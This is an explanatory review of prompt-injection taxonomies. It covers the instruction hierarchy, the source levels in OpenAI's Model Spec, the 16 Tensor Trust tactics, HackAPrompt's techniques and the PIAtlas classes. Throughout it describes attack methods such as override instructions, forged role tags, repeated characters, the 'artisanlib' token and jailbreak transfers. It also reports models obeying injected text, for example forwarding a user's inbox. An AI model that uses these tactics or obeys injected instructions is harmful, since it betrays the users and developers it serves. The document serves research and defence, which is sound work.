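# Taxonomies of prompt injection tactics and what they show about how language models weigh instructions from different sources

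## What is prompt injection, and whose instructions should a model follow?

Prompt injection is text that gets a language model to set aside the instructions of the developer or user it should serve. It can affect any program built on a language model that handles text from people its developer does not control, including email assistants, coding agents, support chatbots and browsers that act for their users. OWASP, a foundation that publishes rankings of software security risks, has put prompt injection first in every edition of its list for language-model applications since 2023. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey that merges twenty public collections of injections, cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections. They also cite EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click by the victim. Since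 late 2025, OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have said publicly that developers can contain the problem but, in practice, cannot solve it.

Suppose a developer instructs a translation assistant to translate all user input into French. A user pastes in a neighbour's email about a garden party, and the last sentence of the email asks for a poem about the sea instead of a translation. The assistant should return the whole email in French, including that sentence. If it writes a poem, it has followed the email instead of the developer. An unwanted poem is harmless, but the same failure is serious in a program that can take actions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an email assistant that reads a message with a hidden command and forwards the user's entire inbox to a stranger.

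### One stream of tokens

A model receives the developer's instruction and the neighbour's email in a single sequence, called the context. Software builds this sequence by cutting all the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joining them together. The context holds the standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any documents or web pages the program has fetched. To keep these apart, the software wraps each piece in role tags, which are markers that show its source, or role.

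*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) says that a role tag conveys the source of the text, how the model should read it, and what kind of text the model should produce next. A user tag marks text as external, possibly hostile, and in need of a reply. An assistant tag marks the model's own output, which it should continue. A tool tag marks outside content, such as a web page, that the model should use but never obey. Models that reason before they answer also have a tag for that reasoning, and they should act on its conclusions.

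The word "system" has changed meaning. For Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, a system message comes from the application's developer and sets out general instructions, limits and available tools. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, system messages come from OpenAI itself, and developers have a separate role. Researchers mostly keep the older usage, in which the system prompt contains the standing instructions of whoever builds or runs the application.

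The application sets these roles, so someone who controls only the words of a web page cannot relabel the page. But how informative the tags are depends on the developer. Wallace and colleagues point out that people who build a summarising tool typically put the task and the text to summarise into one message, under a single tag. They advise developers to put the task in the system message and the outside text in the user message. Even then, the user tag is ambiguous, because OpenAI defines the user role both as input from end users and as a catch-all for data that the developer wants to supply. The garden-party email therefore arrives under the same tag as a request the user actually made.

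Damianakis and Psounis give the formal picture. They write the context as $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ the user's message and $d$ the data: retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages, stored memories. The model should follow the instructions in $s$ and $u$ and treat $d$ strictly as content. An attacker writes a text $x$, which is $k$ tokens long and draws on a vocabulary $V$, and gets it into the context. If $x$ sits in $u$, the injection is direct. If it sits in one of the segments of $d$, the injection is indirect. The model produces a response $R$, and a fixed test, JUDGE, decides whether $R$ achieves the attacker's objective $O$ in violation of the application's rules or the user's intent. Because models generate text partly at random, the same $x$ can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The attacker therefore wants the text with the highest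 probability of success:

$$\sup_{x \in V^k} \Pr_{R \sim \mathrm{LLM}(\mathcal{T}(C,x))}\left[\mathrm{JUDGE}(R,O)=\mathrm{True}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(C,x)$ is the context with $x$ inserted. A user who asks the translation service for a poem, hoping to get one for free, makes a direct injection. The same sentence is an indirect injection if it is in the neighbour's email and the assistant fetches that email itself. An email that the user pastes in fits neither category cleanly, since it arrives in $u$ but the user did not write it.

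### Injection and jailbreaking

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. Injection and jailbreaking overlap, but Damianakis and Psounis argue that neither contains the other, because an injection needs a trusted instruction to override and a jailbreak does not. If a customer's message gets a shop's support chatbot to recommend a competitor, that is only an injection, because the recommendation breaks the shop's rules but is not something safety training teaches a model to refuse. If a model has no system prompt, the "grandma exploit", in which a user puts a forbidden request inside a story about a grandmother, is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is no developer instruction to override.

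Many real attacks work against both the model's training and its system message. In an example of jailbreaking from Wallace and colleagues, a user tells a chatbot instructed by its system message to be harmless that its safe mode is off, then requests a phishing email. Injections also differ in their goals. Researchers call an attack hijacking if it makes the model act against its instructions, and extraction if it makes the model reveal them.

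The distinction limits what a successful attack can show. When someone jailbreaks a bare model, their request conflicts with the model's training. The result reveals little about how the model ranks two sources in its context, because only one source gave an instruction.

### The instruction hierarchy as a norm

Calling the poem a failure assumes that the developer's instruction should have taken priority. Wallace and colleagues made that assumption an explicit rule. In their account, injection, extraction and jailbreaks all work because models often give text from strangers the same priority as text from the developer. They compared this to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Operating systems addressed that danger by assigning levels of privilege, and Wallace and colleagues proposed the same for language models. Under their instruction hierarchy,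 system messages take precedence over user messages, and user messages over third-party content.

The rule applies only when instructions conflict. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that is aligned with the higher-ranked ones. If the system message sets up a car-salesman bot, a customer may ask it to speak Spanish or to name the best family car in a price range. A request to act as a gardening helper or to sell a car for a dollar is misaligned. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can proceed without it, and refuse otherwise. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never followed lower-ranked text would be safe from injection but much worse at following instructions. They make a similar distinction for confidentiality. The bot should decline to recite its system message but should answer a user who asks whether it has a browser.

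Some tasks require no judgement about which instructions in the input to follow. Wallace and colleagues hold that the input to a closed task such as summarising contains no aligned instructions, because the model should summarise the text whatever it contains. One of their training examples asks for the main verbs in a passage that is itself an order to become a greeting bot. The correct answer lists the passage's verbs. Translation works the same way, so the model should translate any instructions in the garden-party email rather than follow them, even though the email carries a user tag.

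The treatment of open-ended assistants in "The Instruction Hierarchy" is more debatable. The paper counts a request as misaligned even if it is merely unrelated to the bot's job, such as a question to a car salesman bot about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's later rules are looser because they let a user's request stand unless it conflicts with the letter or implied intent of a higher instruction. An experimenter scoring answers to the fluid-flow question would get different failure rates under the two standards.

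In the Model Spec of October 2025, OpenAI assigned all text to one of six levels:

| Level | Where the text comes from | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Root sections of the Spec | Nobody |
| System | System sections of the Spec; OpenAI's system messages | OpenAI, through a system message |
| Developer | Developer messages; developer-level defaults in the Spec | Root and system rules prevail; developers can change the defaults |
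| User | User messages; user-level defaults in the Spec | All higher levels prevail; users and developers can change the defaults explicitly |
| Guideline | Guideline sections of the Spec | Users and developers, even by implication |
| No authority | Assistant and tool messages; quoted or untrusted text | The model ignores instructions here unless a higher level delegates authority to them |

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should first gather every candidate instruction from the Spec itself and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It should then drop any that conflicts with a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that looks like a mistake. A user's second message can therefore cancel instructions in the user's first message, but not the developer's instructions. OpenAI also instructs the model not to let lower-level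 text change how it interprets higher-level principles, whether that text is a bare command or a moral appeal.

OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. The order of authority appears not to have changed. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". He did notice that one principle, the duty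 to control and communicate side effects, had moved a long way down, from root to user level.

Other companies publish rules in different styles. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Damianakis and Psounis combined several vendors' documents into one ranking. The hard rules of the company that trained the model come first, followed by the provider's system prompt, the developer's or operator's prompt, and the end user's message. Tool outputs, retrieved documents, web pages and quoted text have no authority. Damianakis and Psounis caution that this is a summary, not a standard, and vendors differ on how much weight a model's own earlier replies should carry.

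### When following the user is correct

Users can override many of the instructions that stand above theirs in the context. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults, which are the company's best guess at what people want when they have not said. A user who asks for a roast should get one, despite a default against abuse. A hint is enough to change defaults on tone and style, so a user who wants the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Changing defaults on truthfulness and objectivity requires an explicit instruction. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules in the October 2026 version are still defaults.

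The Spec ranks a developer's instructions above the user's, but it also asks the model to respect their implied intent, and a developer who wrote "keep answers short" may not mind if a user asks for a long one. This affects how to interpret conflict trials, a common type of experiment in which two sources give instructions that cannot both be followed. Researchers report a system compliance rate, the share of trials in which the model follows the system instruction instead of the user's. A rate below 100% shows disobedience only if the user had no right to change the system instructions.

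### Tactics that people can name

A taxonomy of prompt injection groups injected texts by tactic, meaning a recurring way of wording or structuring them. Some grouping is unavoidable because no person or machine could try every possible text. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about $10^{250}$ different texts of only fifty tokens. They argue that effective injections follow a fairly small number of strategies, including imitating the format of a trusted source, obscuring the text and applying social pressure. They classify injections only by how the text is built, not by what it asks for, how it reaches the model or how the attacker found it.

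A taxonomy is interpretable when people can read an injected text, recognise the tactic and name it. For example, two readers could agree that a message pretends to come from the developer. Automated search can produce strings that look like gibberish but still change the model's behaviour. The search program swaps tokens and keeps the swaps that make the desired response more likely, which leaves no tactic for a reader to recognise in these strings. Search programs can also find readable injections, so interpretability depends on the text itself rather than on how it was produced.

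When a prompt injection tactic is written in readable language, its success may seem to show what a model treats as authority. Suppose a request fails on its own but succeeds when the surrounding text claims to come from the developer. One could infer that the claim gave the request its authority. If that inference held for successful tactics in general, a catalogue of them would also describe how models weigh instructions from different sources.

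It is hard to tell from an injection's success or failure how a model weighs instructions. Damianakis and Psounis found that injections usually combine several techniques, so a success can rarely be credited to one tactic. Ye and colleagues point out that a model that obeys a web page may have misidentified the page's text as the user's, or may have identified the source correctly but not followed the ranking of sources, and the output is the same either way. Failed injections are ambiguous too. A model may refuse a web page's request for a file of passwords because it treats web pages as data, or because its training included many requests for password files, and in the second case an unfamiliar request could still succeed. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to vary one feature of the text while holding the rest fixed, or measure what happens inside the model.

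## What tactics did the players of Tensor Trust use?

Tensor Trust is an online game, released in 2023, in which players write instructions to guard an imaginary bank account and use prompt injections to break into other players' accounts. Its designers wanted a large public collection of readable injections, each stored with the instructions it was used against. In *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) sorted the successful attacks into 16 tactics. They also tested whether role tags affected the game's model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

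### How the game works

A player protects an account with three pieces of text: an opening defence, an access code and a closing defence. Suppose the code is "marmalade". The opening defence might tell the model to say "access granted" if the user enters that word and to refuse access otherwise. The closing defence might repeat the rule. The game tests the defence by sending the model all three pieces, with the access code between the two instructions, and saves it only if the model replies "access granted".

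To attack, a player chooses another account and submits a text of up to 500 tokens, which the game puts where the access code would go. The attacker cannot see the defence or the code, but can see the model's reply. If the reply is "access granted", the attacker takes part of the defender's balance. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of the game's full log, reports that the prize is 10% of the balance if the account has a closing defence and 5% if it does not. If the attack fails, the defender earns a small sum.

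In the conference version of the paper, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Tensor Trust*, wrote the rules as formulas. Let $L$ be the model, which takes three texts and returns a reply, and let $G$ be a test that is true when a reply amounts to "access granted". The game saves a defence if

$$G\big(L(d_{\text{open}},\, c_{\text{access}},\, d_{\text{close}})\big) = \text{True}$$

and an attack succeeds if

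$$G\big(L(d_{\text{open}},\, c_{\text{attack}},\, d_{\text{close}})\big) = \text{True}.$$

Only the middle text differs. The attacker is looking for some other text that gets the reply reserved for the code.

Without access codes, a defender could win by getting the model never to say the phrase. The code forces defenders to keep the model responsive to input, as a real application must be. *Tensor Trust*, the post that announced the game, notes that the code also guarantees that every defence can in principle be cracked.

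Many players wrote their access code into their defence, so attackers could extract the code and enter it instead of hijacking the model into saying "access granted".

### Why two words make scoring objective

In Tensor Trust, a program decides whether an attack succeeded by comparing the model's reply with a fixed phrase. It ignores capital letters and any punctuation or symbols around the phrase, but a single extra word makes the attack fail. Two researchers scoring the same log will therefore get the same result, whereas it can take human judgement to decide whether an email assistant has broken its developer's rules.

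The game's exact matching recorded some attacks as failures even though they had largely worked. Chen and colleagues found thousands of replies that began with "access granted" and then carried on, for instance with an offer of help. They gave 104 of these replies to a coder who did not know how the game had scored them. The coder read 69% as granting access and another 29% as partly granting it.

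The game also records some successes in which the model did nothing wrong. A player who enters a stolen access code gets the reply the defence prescribes for it. Some defenders used an injection as their access code, so the model may have granted access because of the code's wording rather than because it matched. Toyer and colleagues therefore did not rely on the game's score alone when they chose attacks to study.

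### The data

The first release contained 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences, or 69,906 and 39,731 without duplicates. By 2024 the collection had grown to 563,349 attacks and 118,377 defences, and players could choose Anthropic's Claude Instant or Google's PaLM 2 to guard their accounts instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Toyer and colleagues based their whole analysis on roughly the first 127,000 attacks, all of them against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

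The larger figure includes a lot of practice. Chen and colleagues counted 415,644 attacks on other players in the full log, of which 7.9% succeeded. In the remaining records, players were trying texts on their own defences or in a sandbox.

The game's rules also influenced what players wrote. To encourage variety, Toyer and colleagues made strong players follow restrictions when attacking weaker accounts, such as using no vowels or only standard English words. Some odd wordings in the collection may be responses to these restrictions rather than to the model.

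### From 3,912 attacks to 16 tactics

Toyer and colleagues based their categories on 3,912 distinct attacks that appeared to have worked. Of these, 1,586 were suspected hijacks. Each had beaten at least one account and been tried on more than one, and the researchers ignored cases in which the text contained the defender's code. The other 2,326 were suspected extractions, in which either the model's reply contained the code or the attacker entered it straight afterwards.

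The researchers then used Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), a statistical method that finds topics, meaning sets of words that tend to appear in the same texts. LDA describes each text as a mixture of topics, which suited this collection because players often combined one tactic for getting past the opening defence with another for producing the right reply.

LDA produced 41 topics. For each one, the researchers read ten randomly chosen attacks and the words most associated with the topic, then wrote down what the players seemed to be doing. Using their own judgement, they dropped topics with no coherent strategy and merged similar ones, which left 16 tactics.

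Toyer and colleagues published the tactics as a plain list. The table below groups them by the weakness each seems to exploit. This grouping is an interpretation of their definitions, not something they measured.

| What it seems to exploit | Tactic | Count | What the player does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness to follow a plain request | Ask directly | 374 | Asks for the prompt or for "access granted", or orders the model to say it |
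| Uncertain status of earlier text | Repeated characters | 304 | Opens with the same character or characters many times over |
| Uncertain status of earlier text | End ambiguity | 193 | Opens with a line implying that the preceding text was ambiguous or wrong |
| Uncertain status of earlier text | Update instructions | 161 | Adds new instructions, or tells the model to change its behaviour or ignore old ones |
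| Tendency to continue a pattern | Response prefix | 221 | Dictates how the reply should open, usually with the standard rejection, and asks for the prompt after it |
| Tendency to continue a pattern | Few-shot | 26 | Supplies examples in which the model grants access |
| A forbidden act presented as another task | Write code | 126 | Asks for code, pseudocode or a manual |
| A forbidden act presented as another task | Creative writing | 52 | Asks for a poem, rap or story that contains the password |
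| A forbidden act presented as another task | Execute code | 35 | Asks the model to run code that prints the phrase |
| A forbidden act presented as another task | Check understanding | 31 | Asks the model to confirm that it understands by explaining its instructions |
| Readiness to take on a role | Sentient door | 109 | Casts the model as a conscious door with a new access code |
| Readiness to take on a role | Roleplay | 22 | Casts the model as a being that reveals the password |
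| Loose matching of the code | Access code placeholder | 51 | Enters a description of the correct code instead of the code |
| Poor handling of unusual text | artisanlib | 83 | Includes the rare token "artisanlib" |
| Poor handling of unusual text | No spaces | 29 | Leaves out the spaces between words |
| Poor handling of unusual text | Binary | 22 | Writes the input in binary code |

Toyer and colleagues call these counts "very rough estimates". One reason is that LDA sorts texts by vocabulary, not intention. The sentient door is a kind of role-play but has its own category, probably because players copied one long text with few changes.

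The counting rule is another source of error. The researchers counted an attack under a topic only if that topic's share of the attack's mixture passed 0.5. The shares add up to one, so an attack can hardly pass 0.5 for two topics. Their example of "end ambiguity" uses three tactics, because it also asks for the instructions in a programming language and dictates the opening of the reply. An attack like this adds to one count at most, and to none if no topic passes 0.5.

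The 16 counts sum to 1,839, less than half of the 3,912 attacks. The rest had no dominant topic or fell into topics the researchers left out. The table includes only attacks that appeared to succeed, so the counts cannot show what share of attempts with each tactic worked.

### What the players seem to have exploited

"Ask directly" is the largest category, so many successful attacks involved little apparent trickery. These attacks are the simplest evidence that a user's text could override a developer's instructions, because the player claimed no authority and did not disguise the request. But a plain request might also succeed because the defence was badly written. If a defence only specifies how to respond to the correct code, it doesn't prohibit the model from answering a question about its instructions.

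The end-ambiguity and update-instructions tactics are closer to a dispute over authority. The player accepts that earlier instructions exist but claims they are confused, finished or out of date. Toyer and colleagues saw some players say there had been a mix-up in the previous message. Others tried to make the preceding text look unrelated by starting with paragraphs of random text, or with the written form of the marker that opens a chat message. Players eventually settled on using blocks of repeated characters instead.

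A player who imitates the marker is forging a role tag, which differs from arguing that the instructions have changed. If the forgery works, the model may have misidentified the source of the text rather than misjudged which source takes priority.

Other tactics have little to do with who is speaking. A model chooses each token of its reply based on all the text before it. If the player gets it to begin with its usual rejection, the reply looks obedient at first, and the rest has to continue from there. In the post announcing *Tensor Trust*, the designers described several early attacks as exploiting an apparent bias towards "behaving inductively". These attacks included requests to complete a sentence or a piece of code, and lists of examples that break the defender's rule.

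Requests for poems, stories and code change the apparent task. For example, if the defender has forbidden the model to state the password, the player might ask for a story in which a character states it. This could succeed because the model gives the player's words too much weight, or because it fails to recognize that the defender's rule covers the story. The second would be a failure to apply an instruction, and would not show whose instruction ranks higher. Role-play could succeed for either reason too.

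In one published attack, a player combined repeated characters and updated instructions with a spy story. A player later told Toyer and colleagues that GPT-4 had written most of the story.

### The message-role test

Toyer and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 Turbo let user instructions override system instructions. The game gives some support for this. It sent the opening defence as a system message and the attack as a user message, so an attack that succeeded against the opening defence overrode a message with a higher-ranking tag. But the game sent the closing defence as a user message too, so the attack often also had to override a later message with the same tag.

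To isolate the effect of the tags, the researchers changed only the roles and kept the three texts and their order the same. They tested five arrangements, each on 100 random samples from their hijacking benchmark and 100 from their extraction benchmark. Both benchmarks are collections of attacks paired with defences. For each arrangement, they measured how many attacks the model resisted and how often it still accepted the correct access code.

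| Opening defence | Attack or code | Closing defence | Hijacks resisted | Extractions resisted | Codes accepted (hijacking / extraction set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | User | User | 25% | 32% | 99% / 97% |
| System | User | System | 22% | 35% | 99% / 94% |
| User | System | User | 28% | 27% | 86% / 83% |
| User | User | User | 31% | 29% | 97% / 95% |
| System | System | System | 19% | 32% | 93% / 92% |

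The third arrangement, which tags the attack as a system message and both defences as user messages, is the most informative. GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted 28% of hijacks, against 25% in the game's normal arrangement, and its resistance to extraction fell only from 32% to 27%. Resistance should have dropped much further if the model gave system text far more weight than user text. Resistance to hijacking also did not improve when both defences were tagged as system messages and the attack as a user message, which should have given the defender the greatest advantage.

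The test is too small to show that the tags had no effect. With 100 samples, a rate near 25% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so most of the differences between arrangements could be chance. The choice of samples may also have hidden a modest benefit. The researchers kept only pairs in which the attack fooled at least two of three models, one of which was GPT-3.5 Turbo with the game's normal arrangement. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to the normal arrangement, because the selection removed many attacks it would have stopped without specifically removing those that another arrangement would have stopped.

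The tags did affect how often the model accepted the correct code. In the hijacking set, acceptance fell from 99% to 86% when the code came in a system message and the defences came in user messages, possibly because defences often tell the model what to do if "the user" enters the code, and the code no longer came from the user. GPT-3.5 Turbo may therefore have distinguished between the tags without strongly ranking one above the other.

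OpenAI had already warned developers about this. A contributor to *The role of system prompts*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's documentation as saying that the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo "does not always pay strong attention to system messages". In the same documentation, OpenAI promised that future models would give them more attention. Tensor Trust used the June 2023 version, and OpenAI's researchers did not publish their instruction hierarchy until 2024. The role test is good evidence about a model that OpenAI had not yet thoroughly trained to rank its sources, but it cannot show how models with that training behave.

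### Quirks of one model

Some tactics depended on peculiarities of GPT-3.5 Turbo unrelated to authority. The clearest case is the string "artisanlib", which contains no instruction or claim to be the developer. Toyer and colleagues observed that adding it to an attack often made the model ignore the text before or after it.

Players built on an earlier discovery of the string. In May 2023, for *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 "Unspeakable" Glitch Tokens*, Fell asked ChatGPT to repeat lists of 200 tokens at a time and noted which ones it left out or changed. The search covered 28,000 of the just over 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and "artisanlib" was among those ChatGPT had trouble repeating.

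The likely cause is how developers build a model's vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that developers usually create the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, separately from the model and with a smaller set of texts. A string that is frequent in those texts gets its own token. If the string then hardly ever appears in the model's training data, the model never learns how to use the token and can respond to it with invented or garbled text. Land and Bartolo found such under-trained tokens in every model they tested, typically making up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the same tokens. GPT-4o has a different tokenizer with problem tokens of its own, so an attack that relies on one odd token does not show how models in general weigh instructions from different sources.

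Repeated characters are harder to classify because players used them to try to separate the model from the opening defence, yet repetition can disrupt a model even without an attack. People had already noticed that repeating a letter could make GPT-3.5 Turbo produce random web text. A later study of other models, *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), suggests a mechanism. It measured the size of the internal values that Llama 2, an open model from Meta, computes for each token. As a word repeats, these values grow until they resemble those of the special token that marks the beginning of a text. The same pattern appeared in two other Llama generations and in Mistral, another open model.

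If GPT-3.5 Turbo worked the same way, it could have treated a long block of repeated characters as the start of a new text, and the opening defence as part of something else. That would fit what the players were trying to do. It would also mean that the tactic worked by corrupting the model's representation of the text, without leading the model to treat the player as having authority. Nobody has tested this explanation on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2025 study was not about overriding instructions.

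Defenders could stop an attack by exploiting a bug in OpenAI's service rather than in the model. Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to output the written form of the marker that ends a chat message often caused errors in the service partway through the reply. Toyer and colleagues concluded that resisting prompt injection requires bug-free software around the model as well as a reliable model.

The researchers also adapted three promising attacks for use outside the game, against ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. All three chatbots declined a direct request for a joke about a particular head of state. The researchers combined each attack with ten wordings of the request and, for comparison, added an irrelevant passage from a bicycle review to the same requests. One attack reliably produced the joke from all three chatbots, while the other two did no better than the bicycle review.

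The joke test is closer to jailbreaking than to a conflict between a developer and a user, but it had a control that the game lacked. A player who won with a long, elaborate text had no reason to find out which parts mattered, or whether an unrelated passage of the same length would have worked as well.

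## How do taxonomies divide the tactics, and where do they disagree?

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) lists 29 techniques, its word for tactics. The list draws on earlier papers and on at least 600,000 prompts that more than 2,800 people wrote for HackAPrompt, an online prompt injection competition held in 2023. Toyer and colleagues had found 16 tactics in Tensor Trust. Other published schemes have two, five or forty categories.

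The totals differ mainly because researchers sort by different things. Some sort by what the attacker wants, and others by how the text reaches the model, by the stage of an attack, or by the weakness in training that lets it succeed. In October 2026 Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 of these schemes and proposed their own, PIAtlas, which sorts only by how the injected text is built.

### HackAPrompt's 29 techniques

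The competition had ten challenges. Each was a template that a real application might use, such as one for translation or story writing, with a slot for the entrant's text. A program checked whether the model produced a fixed phrase or revealed a hidden key. Entrants could attack GPT-3, ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) or FLAN-T5-XXL, an open model from Google. They solved nine challenges within days, but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis.

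Toyer and colleagues used a statistical method to generate candidate topics. Schulhoff and colleagues started from the literature instead. They listed every technique that earlier papers described, removed duplicates, added attacks they had seen in the competition, and picked one definition wherever two papers used similar names for different things.

Two kinds of link connect the techniques. The first means "is a kind of", as typos are a kind of obfuscation. The second means "is a part of", as a simple instruction is part of a "special case" attack, which adds a statement that some special rule applies. A "context ignoring" attack has both kinds of link. It contains a simple instruction plus an order to disregard other instructions, and it is a kind of "compound instruction", which is any attack with two or more instructions. Almost every prompt in the collection is a compound instruction.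 The network therefore describes how people assemble attacks, but it does not put each attack in a single category.

Some of the 29 techniques reflect the rules of the competition. Attempts often failed because ChatGPT produced the required phrase and then kept writing. One team found that a very long input left the model room for only a few more tokens, so the reply stopped in time. Schulhoff and colleagues named this "context overflow". Scores on the leaderboard jumped because the organisers had doubled the points for beating ChatGPT. The technique satisfied an exact-match scoring rule, but it has no bearing on whose instructions come first, because the model was already following the entrant.

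To find out which techniques were common, the researchers gave GPT-4 their definitions and had it sort 1,000 prompts. Its labels matched their own about 75% of the time. The paper's text lists context ignoring as the most common technique apart from simple and compound instructions, but the chart caption lists "context continuation", which Damianakis and Psounis read as adding a further task to the one the developer set. The discrepancy is probably a writing error, but with that much disagreement over labels, the order of two categories of similar size is uncertain anyway.

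### What the schemes sort by

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) divided attacks by two goals, hijacking the model's task and leaking its prompt. Schulhoff and colleagues expanded the list to six goals and made hijacking a subtype of "harmful information generation", so even two taxonomies that sort by goal can disagree.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) give two reasons why safety training fails. One is "competing objectives", where the model's training to follow instructions works against its training to refuse. The other is "mismatched generalisation", where the safety training does not extend to some form of text that the model can read, such as an encoding.

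In its 2025 report AI 100-2, NIST, the US standards agency, classifies attacks by the attacker's objective, such as breaching privacy, and by the capability the attacker needs, such as control over training data. Damianakis and Psounis describe OWASP's current entry, from August 2026, as a mixture of delivery route, propagation and encoding.

Two schemes from 2026 divide an attack into parts. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, by Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, uses seven stages modelled on the spread of malware. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* breaks a single injection into components with different functions, including the carrier, the concealment and the payload.

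These schemes can classify the same event differently without contradicting one another. Suppose the translation assistant fetches the neighbour's email about the garden party and obeys its request for a poem. This is a hijack by goal, an indirect injection by delivery, and a plain command by construction. It would still be a plain command if the user had typed the request. Wei and colleagues' scheme does not cover this event, because safety training does not teach models to refuse poems.

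Taxonomies also disagree about what counts as prompt injection. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* notes that OWASP's 2025 list treated jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis treat the two as only partly overlapping, and they leave out collections that contain only jailbreaks.

Researchers also disagree about how finely to divide construction. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) has five attack types. A 2026 survey by Wang, Li and colleagues puts most handwritten attacks into one category, "manual template". Damianakis and Psounis found that only 8 of the 29 schemes they compared most closely have a separate category for text that imitates the format of a trusted source, and that NIST's and OWASP's schemes have none. A reader relying on those two documents would miss a tactic that bears directly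 on how models identify their sources.

### PIAtlas: six decisions and six classes

Damianakis and Psounis did not begin by collecting attacks and grouping them. They imagined an attacker whose request is fixed, and asked what else in the text the attacker could change to make the model comply. To answer, they described what a model does with an instruction in its context as six decisions:

1. It reads the text.
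2. It attributes the text to a source.
3. It recognises the text as an instruction and ranks it against the instructions it already has.
4. It weighs the reasons for complying.
5. It judges the request within its situation.
6. It chooses the form of its response.

Each decision is supposed to depend on a different part of the injected text. An attacker can change any of these parts without changing the request, and each part corresponds to one class of construction. The classes divide into 34 techniques, and the techniques into 131 sub-techniques, which are recognisable forms a technique takes in real texts.

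| Class | Part that changes | What it is thought to exploit | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Training to follow instructions; weak separation of instructions from data | Plain command, override, task embedding, emphasis, indirect phrasing, execution rules, proxy request |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Trust in the format of a conversation | Delimiters, control tokens, structured-data disguise, fabricated dialogue, counterfeit tool results |
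| Obfuscation | Legibility to inspection | Filters and safety training that cover mostly plain text | Character perturbation, encoding, language switching, fragmentation, overload, non-semantic sequence, rewording, surrogate syntax |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Susceptibility to social pressure, learned from human writing; trained helpfulness | Authority claim, emotional appeal, urgency and threat, pretext, commitment, social proof, argument and obligation |
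| Scenario framing | The situation | Behaviour tied to the usual assistant role; skill at role-play | Persona, simulation, fiction and hypotheticals, game or challenge |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Trained response formats; the tendency to continue a reply as it began | Response priming, refusal suppression, forced format |

Most of the names are self-explanatory, but five need defining. "Indirect phrasing" includes stating a wish as a fact instead of an order. "Execution rules" specify when or how the model should carry out an instruction, such as only after some event. A "proxy request" asks for a different task whose output contains what the attacker wants, as when a Tensor Trust player asked for the defender's rules as pseudocode. "Surrogate syntax" means writing an instruction as data or code, and "commitment" means getting the model to agree to something small first.

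A single criterion divides the techniques within each class. For structural spoofing, it is the trusted element that the text imitates, and for social engineering, it is the principle of persuasion. Damianakis and Psounis accept a construction as a technique only if it meets four conditions. A reader must be able to see it in the text. It must change the part that its class covers while leaving the request unchanged. It must act on the model, not on a human reader or a detector, and no other technique in the class can already cover it.

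All of the six decisions except legibility have a counterpart in OpenAI's Model Spec, which has rules on the ranking of sources, moral appeals, role-play and output formats. This match makes the six decisions a reasonable list of what a well-behaved model should consider. It is weaker evidence of what models do, because the Spec prescribes behavior rather than describing it.

### Sorting a message

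PIAtlas assigns classes to stretches of text rather than to whole attacks. Each stretch is the shortest one that changes a single part, and an attack receives every class assigned to its stretches. When a stretch fits two definitions, PIAtlas chooses between them by the part that the stretch changes. Only obfuscation can share a stretch with another class, because it rewrites the words that form the other construction.

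Each class has a test that annotators can apply without guessing what the attacker intended. Every test compares the text with a bare command to see whether the source, the reason or the situation has changed. Annotators first decode any disguised text, because they cannot apply the other tests until they can read it. They then check for structural spoofing, output coercion, scenario framing, social engineering and instruction manipulation, in that order. Even a bare command meets the test for instruction manipulation, so every injection gets a class.

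A set of boundary rules settles the cases that are easy to confuse:

| Feature | Class | Similar feature | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority shown by a tag, special token or fake tool output | Structural spoofing | The same authority claimed in prose | Social engineering |
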